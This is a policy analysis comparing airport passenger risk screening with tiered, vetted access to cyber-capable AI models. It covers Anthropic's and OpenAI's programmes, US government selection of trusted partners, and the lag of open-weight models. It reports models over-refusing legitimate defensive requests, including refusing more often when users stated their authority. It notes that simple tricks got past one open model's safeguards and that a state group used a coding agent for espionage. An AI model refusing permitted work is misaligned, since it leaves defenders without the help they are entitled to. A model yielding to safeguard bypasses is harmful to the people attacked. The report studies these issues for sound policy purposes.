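# Risk-based screening of users for access to cyber-capable AI models

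## Background: vetted access to AI and risk-based screening at airports

Some AI models can now find flaws in computer systems and write code that exploits them. The companies that sell these cyber-capable models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, block much of this work by default and relax the blocks for users they have vetted. US airport security takes a similar approach. Since 2011, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the federal agency that screens air passengers, has given lighter checks to travellers it considers low-risk so that its staff can spend more time on everyone else.

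American aviation authorities have sorted passengers by risk, on and off, for about fifty years. A company that wants to sort the users of an AI model by risk faces many of the same decisions: whether to restrict access at all, what to check about applicants, how strict to be, how to resist people who game the process, what to keep checking after granting access, and how to tell whether the screening works. We examine what aviation's models and record can teach about each decision, and where the comparison fails.

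### Why refusal rules are not enough

A penetration tester breaks into a computer system with the owner's permission, to find its weak points before a criminal does. The tester and the criminal use the same techniques and can type the same request to an AI model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may want to patch them or exploit them. Security work that can help both defenders and attackers is called dual-use.

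A rule that looks only at the text of a request has to treat a security tester and a criminal the same. Asking them what they intend does not help much, because the criminal can lie. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models with two requests for the same actions: searching a company's cloud storage for files that looked like passwords, downloading them and wiping the access logs. The requests differed only in their introductory wording, but all three models refused one and complied with the other. The paper concludes that a user's true intent cannot in general be deduced from the request, and proposes judging the technical content instead: how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm could follow, and how often honest users ask for such a thing. This makes refusals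 more consistent, but a tester and a criminal who need the same exploit still get the same answer.

Because of this confusion, models refuse some honest users. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts, all for legitimate defence, from a US college competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. The three models in the study refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting evasive or uselessly generic answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system against attack. The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students stated their authority, for instance by writing that they were on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of prompts without such a statement. When the researchers removed the statement from those prompts, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models date from 2024, so these rates do not describe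 current models.

Campbell and colleagues treat the finding on authority as a failure of the models, which is fair in the students' case. But a model that believed every such statement would also help impostors. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) describe a user who claims to be a security engineer at Wikipedia and asks an AI agent to attack a test version of the site's login page. The agent refuses because it cannot check the claim. An agent that always refused such requests would be of little use to professionals, but Jones, Dziemian and colleagues write that agents cannot reliably verify authorisation. Somebody therefore has to establish outside the conversation who the user is and what the user has permission to do.

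### Default safeguards and trusted tiers

Default safeguards are the refusals and automatic blocks that apply to unvetted users. Some come from training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests. Others come from a request classifier, an automatic filter that scores a request or a whole session and can block it. A trusted tier is a level of access open only to vetted users, with weaker safeguards than the default or with stronger models.

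*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes giving defenders better AI than attackers can get, describes a filter that blocks dual-use requests from most users but allows them from authorised researchers. The developer needs a filter that sorts requests accurately and withstands attempts to trick it, as well as a way to identify the researchers, authenticate them when they log in and monitor what they do with the access.

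OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how responses differ by access level. The prompt asks for a proof of concept, a working demonstration of an attack, for a published flaw in a web software component. At the default level, the system flags the chat as a possible security risk, or the model declines and offers scanners and detection rules. The same model gives a vetted user the exploit code, a vulnerable test server to try it on and written instructions, but declines if the user then asks it to run the exploit against a live web address. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a version for a smaller group under stronger verification, builds the attack on the live target and tries it out on a local test server. OpenAI trained this version mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable.

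Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program follows the same pattern. Anyone can use the company's generally available models to review code or patch known flaws, but a user who wants to validate exploits may need approval first.

Vetting is the review that determines whether an applicant enters a trusted tier. It includes know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and what they do. The term KYC comes from banking, where the checks protect institutions against fraud, money laundering, corruption and terrorist financing, according to Security Magazine. Linder and colleagues suggest a scale from basic registration to full KYC validation, with more permissive help for users who have proved more about themselves.

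### Passenger prescreening in the United States

The first passenger profiles date from the early 1970s. Before airports began screening every passenger in 1973, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used rudimentary profiles to decide whom to search, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2014 report *Risk-Based Approaches to Airline Passenger Screening*. After 1973, screening relied mostly on metal detectors and X-ray machines.

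Profiling returned in computerised form after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988. The FAA required all US airlines to run computer-assisted passenger screening (first called CAPS, later CAPPS) by the end of 1998. The system compared each booking with criteria the FAA had derived from the characteristics of past attackers. The criteria were secret, but reportedly included one-way tickets and payment in cash. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Technologies Deployed to Improve Aviation Security* (1999) estimated that the system selected 3 to 8% of passengers. Airlines either scanned the bags of these "selectees" for explosives or made sure the bags did not fly without their owners. The council thought the system useful, but noted that there was no quantitative measure of how well it worked.

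On 11 September 2001 prescreening selected at least nine of the nineteen hijackers, but this did not stop the attacks. The 9/11 Commission's *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*, a preliminary staff account, attributes seven of the selections to the CAPPS criteria and two to inadequate identification. Selection affected only a passenger's checked bags, and four of the nine had checked none. Screeners did not have to search selectees or their hand luggage more closely, because the FAA was worried about bombers who would not board the aircraft themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Aviation Security-Related Findings and Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission* lists among the weaknesses the attackers exploited that the process was aimed at bombers and did little to stop hijackers. The failure was in how selectees were handled. The system sorted passengers fairly well,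 flagging nearly half of the hijackers and well under a tenth of ordinary passengers, although nineteen men in a single plot are a small sample.

The TSA, which Congress created after the attacks, announced a successor in 2002. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2004), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, sets out how CAPPS II would have worked:

1. The passenger gives a full name, home address, home telephone number and date of birth when booking.
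2. Commercial data companies compare these details with their own records and return a score for how likely the identity is to be genuine.
3. The TSA runs the passenger against government databases, including intelligence data, and assigns a category of acceptable, unknown or unacceptable risk.
4. At check-in, an acceptable passenger gets ordinary screening, an unknown one gets extra checks, and an unacceptable one gets no boarding pass and a conversation with the police.

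TSA officials estimated that the existing system was sending 15% of passengers to extra screening, and expected CAPPS II to send 1 to 3%. Privacy groups objected to the scoring and to the use of commercial data, and GAO found that the TSA had fully dealt with only one of eight issues Congress had raised. The agency had not, among other things, verified the accuracy of the databases or set up a process for passengers to correct errors. It abandoned CAPPS II in 2004 without ever putting it into operation.

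Its replacement, Secure Flight, was narrower. It compares passengers' names and dates of birth with government watchlists. The TSA introduced it on domestic flights in 2009 and on international flights in 2010. Passengers who match the No Fly List cannot board, and those who match the Selectee List receive additional screening. Congress barred the agency from scoring passengers by algorithm or using commercial data other than the airlines' booking records.

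The TSA was also trying to identify low-risk passengers. The 2001 law that founded the agency provided for "trusted passenger programs" (Beckner, 2015, *Risk-Based Security and the Aviation System*). In the first, Registered Traveler, private companies enrolled members. The TSA stopped running background checks on them in 2008, reasoning that it already compared every passenger with the watchlists. A year later the largest of the companies, which had more than 200,000 members, went bankrupt.

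TSA PreCheck is the best-known trusted traveller programme, a scheme that gives vetted passengers lighter screening. It began in October 2011 with selected frequent flyers and members of existing border-crossing schemes, and in December 2013 the TSA opened the first enrolment centre for the general public. Applicants paid $85, gave fingerprints and went through a check of criminal, immigration and intelligence records. Members keep their shoes, belts and light jackets on and leave laptops in their bags. They still go through residual screening, meaning the checks that apply even to people with trusted status. They walk through a metal detector, and the TSA picks some of them at random for a fuller search.

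### Profiling and trusted status

CAPPS and Secure Flight identify high-risk travelers for more scrutiny, while PreCheck identifies low-risk travelers for less. The two approaches run side by side at American airports, but they require different evidence and fail in different ways.

Under profiling, screeners depart from the normal procedure only when they see some sign of danger, so they give normal treatment to people they know nothing about and to attackers whom the profile misses. Trusted status instead requires some sign of safety, and people go through the normal procedure until they supply it. An honest applicant whom the agency rejects is no worse off than before, but an attacker whom it admits faces weaker checks than the public does. Admitting an attacker by mistake therefore leaves security lower than if the programme did not exist, unless screeners use the time the programme saves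 to catch someone else.

Trusted tiers for AI models follow the design of PreCheck. Default safeguards apply to everyone except applicants who provide favourable information about their identity, employer or line of work. Having no known history of wrongdoing is not enough. Request classifiers are closer to CAPPS because they check what a user asks for signs of danger. A complete scheme uses both methods, profiling requests and granting trusted status to people.

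GAO's *Aviation Security* (2014) describes how the TSA began to run automated risk assessments on all passengers to find more people for the PreCheck lanes. The number of passengers receiving expedited screening rose by about 300% in October 2013, as the TSA introduced this and other methods. Many of these passengers had never applied. The TSA was now using scoring, which had contributed to the end of CAPPS II, to choose passengers for lighter screening rather than extra scrutiny, and trusted status no longer meant that someone had vetted the holder individually.

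### Errors and base rates

Any screening system makes two kinds of mistake. It can flag someone who is not a threat (a false positive) or fail to flag someone who is (a false negative).

| | Flagged as a threat | Treated as safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious user or request** | True positive: the attacker is stopped | False negative: the attacker gets through |
| **Honest user or request** | False positive: the defender is stopped | True negative: the defender gets through |

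An AI company can make either mistake at two points, when it judges an applicant and when it judges a request. In an earlier version of its programme's help page, Anthropic said it expected false positives at both points, wrongly rejecting some eligible applicants and blocking some legitimate work by approved users. The 12.2% in the study by Campbell and colleagues is a false positive rate for requests. Their data contain no attackers, so the study cannot show how many false negatives the same models would have produced.

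Some aviation sources use the opposite convention. Because PreCheck is meant to identify low-risk people, these sources may call a passenger who passes the vetting a "positive". A false positive is then a terrorist with trusted status, which the table above counts as a false negative. Anyone who takes an error rate from the aviation literature therefore needs to check which group the source counts as positive.

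The base rate is the share of malicious people among all those screened. At airports it is tiny. The National Research Council counted more than 600 million passengers a year on US airlines and assumed that a bomb would destroy one aircraft every ten years, or roughly one bomber in six billion passenger journeys. At a selection rate of 3 to 8%, CAPPS would have flagged between 180 and 480 million journeys over those ten years. Even if it had caught the bomber, all the other flags would have been false positives. At the 1% rate that the TSA hoped for from CAPPS II, there would still have been 60 million false positives.

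Attackers are presumably far more common among people who ask an AI company for help with exploits than among airline passengers. The size of the difference is hard to establish because an attacker who applies for a trusted tier has a strong incentive to look like a defender.

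## What current programmes require and what they unlock

Each company's entry requirements determine what an impostor has to fake. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both ran tiered programmes for security work, with published entry rules. The US government had also begun to help choose which organisations got access to the strongest models first, under unpublished rules.

### Project Glasswing and the first Cyber Verification Program

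Anthropic started by choosing which companies would get access. On 7 April 2026, it gave a group of large technology and security companies a preview of Claude Mythos, an unreleased model that was its most advanced at the time (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, 2026). This initiative, Project Glasswing, was for organisations that secure critical software. Other security teams could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which then had a single level of access and relaxed the safeguards only on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models.

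Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Vulnerabilities still have to be fixed after they are found, however, and Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October, when it launched a further programme for critical infrastructure, that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The count also does not show whether restricting access to a short list of partners kept the model away from attackers.

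Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published on 6 October, announced that the two schemes would merge into a new programme with three tiers. The merger replaced an invitation list with an application form for most users. Anthropic moved Glasswing members into the top tier without requiring new approval for current models.

### Anthropic's three tiers

All three tiers include the same models: Mythos from version 5.1 onwards, and Opus and Sonnet from version 5.5 onwards. The tiers differ in how far Anthropic relaxes the safeguards. An independent researcher in the lowest tier can therefore use Mythos, which Anthropic had reserved for selected organisations six months earlier.

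**Defense Access** covers security operations, incident response, malware analysis, writing rules to detect attacks, and checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real. Organisations can apply, as can individuals such as open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters, who are paid for the flaws they find. There is no default limit on the number of users.

**Red Team Access** is for people who mainly do offensive security work. A red team attacks its own organisation's or a client's systems, with permission, to test them. This tier allows authorised penetration testing, imitation of known attackers, and the development of exploits and other offensive tools. Only organisations can apply, and each can give access to up to 75 people.

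**Specialized Access** allows authorised attacks on critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques. Anthropic's examples of such infrastructure are flight operating systems, power grids and the networks that move money between banks. Again, only organisations can apply, and the cap is 25 people. Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation, and Anthropic advises most operators to apply for Defense Access.

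Only members of the team named in the application can hold one of the capped seats, and on Anthropic's developer platform every account administrator takes one. A company that exceeds its cap there loses the relaxed safeguards in all its workspaces until it is back under the cap. Defense Access is much looser. On Anthropic's Team plan it applies to every user in the organisation, so one approval can cover many people Anthropic has never examined. The TSA accepted something similar when it began sending passengers to the PreCheck lanes even if they had never applied for the programme.

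Some activity stays prohibited in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with a stated malicious intent.

The last item catches only attackers who announce themselves.

Approval covers an organisation's work on its own code, products and infrastructure. A company that wants to use its access to serve customers needs separate approval for each service. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the company's own staff operate the model and the customer receives only finished work, such as a report. It also accepts some defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. Those customers would in effect hold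 trusted status without vetting.

### What Anthropic asks applicants to show

Individuals who apply for Defense Access need a physical government-issued photo identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and business registration number. All applicants describe their security work.

Organisations must also attest that their accounts use multi-factor authentication, so that a password alone is not enough to sign in, and that they replace their API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use the model on an account's behalf. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require sign-in methods that resist phishing and will stop allowing long-lived keys. It aims to decide these applications within two days.

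Red Team Access requires evidence of professional standing, and the evidence varies with the applicant:

- **An in-house red team** shows that its organisation has a security programme, for example through a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for at least a year. It names its team and leader and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also supplies one sign of skill: staff certifications, public research or a redacted test report.
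- **A security or penetration testing firm** needs one credential in its own name. It can be a testing accreditation, full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, recent credit for a vulnerability in the public CVE catalogue, or the authority to assign CVE numbers.
- **A smaller testing firm** without such a credential needs a business registration at least one year old, public information about its services and at least two certified testers. It also needs a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.
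- **A government red team** gives the same details as an in-house team but does not have to document a wider security programme.

Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as public registries, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. For internal controls, it relies more on the applicant organisation to attest that it uses phishing-resistant sign-in, company accounts, devices it controls, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. The employer, rather than Anthropic, therefore checks the backgrounds of the people who will use the model. In PreCheck, by contrast, the government itself checks each applicant's record.

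Anthropic aims to decide Red Team applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

An organisation applying for Specialized Access must show that it has authority to test the target systems and list the activities it cannot carry out with Red Team Access. It must also use single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection. Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government and sets no target time. Its help page does not give the government's criteria or state who decides if the two disagree.

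An honest and competent organisation can still be refused access. In October 2026 Anthropic listed its reasons for refusing organisations, several of which have little to do with the applicant's own conduct. It considers the legal environment in which an organisation operates, including the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

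### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, the scheme later became part of Daybreak, the company's suite of security products, where it determines who can use which capabilities. On 10 August, OpenAI split this access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and released a security model called GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI argued in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that defenders had less and less time to prepare for largely automated attacks.

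OpenAI says Daybreak does not remove all safeguards or refusals, and some safeguards can block approved users even in Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described Blue as access to GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, without its system-level cyber guardrails, which overstates what the tier now offers.

Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches. Red adds penetration testing, exploit development and controlled vulnerability research. The tiers also differ in the models they cover. At the end of November 2026 the position was as follows:

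- **Reduced refusals in Blue and Red:** GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.
- **Reduced refusals in Red, and for Blue users only if their organisation also has Red approval:** GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Astra.
- **Reduced refusals in Red only:** GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.
- **No access without Red:** the specialised security models. GPT-5.6 Cyber is available to every Red organisation, GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval, and GPT-5.5-Cyber remains only for customers who already had it.

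Access to the newest general-purpose models thus requires the stricter vetting. About a week earlier, OpenAI had offered reduced refusals on Astra only to Red customers and was working on extending them to Blue. Because the same approval can unlock more from one month to the next, anyone judging the scheme needs to know the date as well as the tier.

After approval, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular users or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user must then turn on a switch that is off by default. Requests sent with the switch off go through the standard safeguards. Developers who call the newer models directly from their own software must also request the weaker safeguards, or the standard ones apply. These steps limit the weaker safeguards to work that needs them, while a PreCheck lane does not limit lighter passenger screening in this way. They offer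 less protection against an attacker who controls an approved account, because the attacker can turn on the switch too.

For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also verifies the organisation's security setup. Requests from the organisation's own software must come from network addresses on an approved list.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and secure their account with a physical hardware key. OpenAI notes that a few individuals may have Red as an exception, but nobody can apply for the exception. Reduced refusals on the newer models depend on an organisation's Red approval, so an independent researcher normally gets them on no model later than GPT-6 Sol or Luna. Anthropic is more generous, giving individual applicants the same models as its largest customers, though with the tightest safeguards of the three tiers.

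OpenAI publishes less than Anthropic about the evidence it accepts. It may ask an organisation about its security capabilities and the work it wants to do, and request information for verification. It then weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Paying for a contract does not guarantee approval. OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, states that the company does not expect the added identification and information about professional use to prevent all misuse, and that it relies on them together with its other safeguards.

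Like Anthropic, OpenAI restricts the tiers to internal work. A separate partner programme lets approved security companies, such as Cloudflare and Cisco, build OpenAI's capabilities into their products.

### Access through Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Customers who use Claude through Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry can apply for any of the three tiers of Anthropic's programme, but they must first link their cloud account to an Anthropic account and prove that they administer it. Anthropic decides whether to approve each application. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, customers must accept an additional safety agreement and turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location.

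Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires human review of automated safety flags by default, but Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support it. For now, Anthropic therefore admits Bedrock customers only if they already have an exemption from its data retention rules. A company that sells its model through other firms has to check that each of them can support the controls its trusted tier depends on.

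### The US government's "trusted partners"

President Trump gave the federal government a role in choosing who gets early access when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. The order instructs agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to select those partners.

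The 30 days run before release to the partners, not to the public, as Latham & Watkins pointed out in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. The firm also noted that the criteria for choosing partners did not yet exist. The only purposes the order gives for early access are to promote secure innovation and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

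The order cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing, and participation is formally voluntary, but it has looked less so in practice. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted entities. OpenAI objected to this becoming the long-term default. Quartz (2026) relayed a July report by CNBC, citing one person familiar with the matter, that a new government programme called Gold Eagle would decide which partners received new models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the change as a shift of power from the companies to the government.

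The administration finalised a framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework would require high-security storage for the models and detailed logs of who used them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and several officials rather than a single office would carry out the reviews. Axios could not establish who would count as a trusted partner, or whether any foreign government would qualify. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers until US systems were secure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

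In mid-October, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests that a place on the whitelist may be one of the things American companies want most, although people outside the administration are unsure how the scheme works.

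The FAA also kept its CAPPS criteria secret, with some reason, because a hijacker who knew them could have avoided paying in cash. Secrecy is harder to defend for trusted status, because applicants have to supply favourable evidence and cannot do so without knowing what counts. It also prevents outsiders from telling whether the government selects partners for their security, their importance or their political connections.

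### A proposal to rank defenders by importance

Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) bases selection on which defenders would do most to protect everyone else and how safely they could use the tools.

The first step is to measure the model's cybersecurity skill. The paper uses a scale from the UK AI Security Institute that runs from 0 (none) to 6 (equal to a well-resourced state). If a model scores differently in different areas, its highest score counts. Developers can promote wide access to weak models, manage access to stronger ones and deny all but a few defenders access to the most dangerous.

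The paper sketches three tiers for managed access. It assesses defenders on criticality (how much damage an attack on them would do to others), maturity (how well they can put new tools to use) and security (which affects how easily an attacker could steal their access).

- **Tier 1** holds "keystone defenders", such as the developers of major operating systems, makers of security products and software suppliers. They get full access with minimal safeguards, to the point of automating operations that would otherwise look clearly malicious.
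- **Tier 2** holds other trusted actors, such as startups, smaller suppliers of security for critical infrastructure and independent researchers. They can develop demonstration exploits but cannot get a detailed plan for attacking a named target.
- **Tier 3** is everyone else, with safeguards against dual-use work.

The main objection to such a ranking, which the paper itself raises, is that it favours organisations that are already well protected. Water utilities, schools and hospitals are attractive targets, but they often lack the staff to use or secure a powerful model. In response, the paper proposes favouring suppliers and service providers whose work protects many others. For the most dangerous models, it suggests that only the operator use the model, testing other organisations' defences on their behalf. Anthropic's managed services are a milder version of this approach.

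### Grounds for trust compared

| Scheme and tier | Who can enter | What it unlocks | Grounds for trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic: Defense Access** | Organisations and individuals, with no default cap | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet for defensive work and checking vulnerabilities | Verified identity, stated security work, basic account security |
| **Anthropic: Red Team Access** | Organisations, up to 75 people each | The same models for penetration testing and exploit development | Professional record or accreditation, stronger security controls |
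| **Anthropic: Specialized Access** | Organisations, up to 25 people each | The same models for testing critical infrastructure | Authority to test such systems, demonstrated need, joint review with the US government |
| **OpenAI: Daybreak Blue** | Organisations and adult individuals | Reduced refusals on models up to GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and on some later ones if the organisation has Red | Identity, professional use, benefit to wider security |
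| **OpenAI: Daybreak Red** | Approved organisations | Reduced refusals on newer models as well, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber | As for Blue, with stronger verification and access controls |
| **OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber** | Red organisations with separate approval | OpenAI's newest security model | As for Red, plus a verified security setup |
| **US government: trusted partners** | Organisations that developers and the government select | Covered frontier models before wider release | Criteria unpublished |
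| ***Asymmetry by Design*: Tier 1** | Keystone defenders | Full access with minimal safeguards | High criticality, maturity and security |
| ***Asymmetry by Design*: Tier 2** | Smaller suppliers, startups and researchers | Partial access, including demonstration exploits | Trusted, but less critical, mature or secure |

Anthropic assigns access tiers by the work an applicant does, while *Asymmetry by Design* proposes assigning them by the applicant's importance. A small penetration testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's middle tier, which allows exploit development, but the proposal would rank it below a large software supplier. That supplier would get almost unrestricted access under the proposal, but Anthropic would direct most of the supplier's security staff to Defense Access. Project Glasswing was closer to the proposal, because Anthropic chose its members for the software they protect.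 That selection is why they now hold Specialized Access, whereas a new applicant has to prove that Red Team Access is not enough.

Sorting applicants by task limits how much access each approval allows, though it also gives them a reason to exaggerate what they need. An organisation's importance is harder to fake, since a criminal cannot easily pose as the maker of a major operating system, but it is weak evidence of the intentions of the thousands of people who may work there.

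PreCheck passes or fails applicants on their record alone, and a surgeon gets no preference for doing important work. OpenAI, by contrast, explicitly counts an applicant's benefit to wider security, and *Asymmetry by Design* bases its ranking on that benefit. Under such rules, a developer may admit a riskier applicant because the expected benefit is larger, so a high tier does not necessarily mean a low-risk user.

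## Deciding whether restricting access would stop attackers

A company that refuses to help an attacker may not prevent the attack. The attacker may download another model, use a rival company's, or do the work with ordinary hacking tools. The refusal therefore takes away only the help that the restricted model would have given beyond the attacker's best substitute.

### A simple expression for the harm prevented

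For one type of attacker over one year:

**Harm prevented = N × (R − S) × D**

- **N** is the number of attacks attempted.
- **R** is how much the restricted model would raise the chance that an attack succeeds, in percentage points.
- **S** is how much the best substitute raises it, counting only substitutes the attacker would really use.
- **D** is the average damage from a successful attack.

If S is as large as R, the restriction prevents nothing. The numbers below are invented to show how the expression behaves.

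| Attacker | N | R | S | D | Harm prevented | Harm prevented if there were no substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Novice** | 1,000 | 20 | 8 | $50,000 | $6 million | $10 million |
| **Criminal group** | 50 | 30 | 22 | $2 million | $8 million | $30 million |
| **State** | 2 | 10 | 8 | $100 million | $4 million | $20 million |

The novice's S is low because some novices give up when a model refuses, and others cannot set up a substitute. A criminal group can persist after a refusal and set up a substitute, so it loses less. A state already has skilled staff and its own tools, so any model adds less to its chances of success, but its attacks do so much damage that even a change of two percentage points matters. Ignoring substitutes would raise the estimated total benefit from $18 million to $60 million.

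Small changes in S have large effects on the harm prevented. If a better free model raised the criminal group's S from 22 to 28, the harm prevented would fall from $8 million to $2 million. An estimate of the harm a restriction prevents can therefore be out of date within weeks of a rival releasing a new model.

Some state-sponsored attackers use commercial models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding agent in 2025 to spy on about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The group evidently found the model useful, but this case doesn't show how much worse the group would have done with a substitute.

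Defenders have substitutes too. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2, a free Chinese model, to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models after the safeguards on leading US models hindered the work. A wrongly refused defender also loses R − S, plus the time it takes to switch.

### How far downloadable models lag behind

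The most important substitutes for restricted models are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Their developers cannot monitor or withdraw private copies, and users can remove the safeguards.

In July 2026, open-weight models were well behind the best closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, reports a joint test by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the two governments' evaluators of AI models. Kimi K3 comes from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that released the weights soon afterwards. The evaluators gave it 41 recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, and asked it to build exploits. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the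 target. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The second test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times. The network had no active defenders, and its designers had built an attack route into it.

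Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the evaluators had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so the models compared differ from those the public gets. The comparison is still the right one for deciding whether to restrict access, because R is what an attacker would gain if the company imposed no restriction.

The July result held only until August, when the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Anthropic, found that the model could build complete exploits on its own. On the same V8 benchmark, it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld from the public in April, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). These two figures are not comparable with the July scores,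 which came from different testers. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, while the same tricks failed against safeguarded Claude models.

Anthropic sells a closed model and benefits if open ones look dangerous, but other testers also found GLM-5.3 strong. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular ran the model through 13 multistage attack scenarios. It refused none and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In a separate test of finding flaws planted in open-source code, memorised code had contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code. Scores on well-known software may therefore overstate what a model can do with code it has never seen.

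On 8 December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has had open weights since November, matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Kimi did not refuse any requests. On one network, Kimi finished three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 finished two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That is too few attempts to tell which model is better.

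Neither model completed Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network, which has no planted attack route. A week earlier, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards disabled. So as of December 2026, restricting help at the level of Mythos 5 denies little to an attacker who can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, but restricting the full abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra still denies them a great deal.

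### How many months a restriction buys

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber skills are fairly consistent. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks and the higher one from simulated networks, which the institute considers weaker evidence. In December, the institute thought the gap had "broadly held". CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber skills resembled those of a closed model released four months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a data analysis for the research group Epoch AI, gives a slightly longer lag for GLM-5.3.

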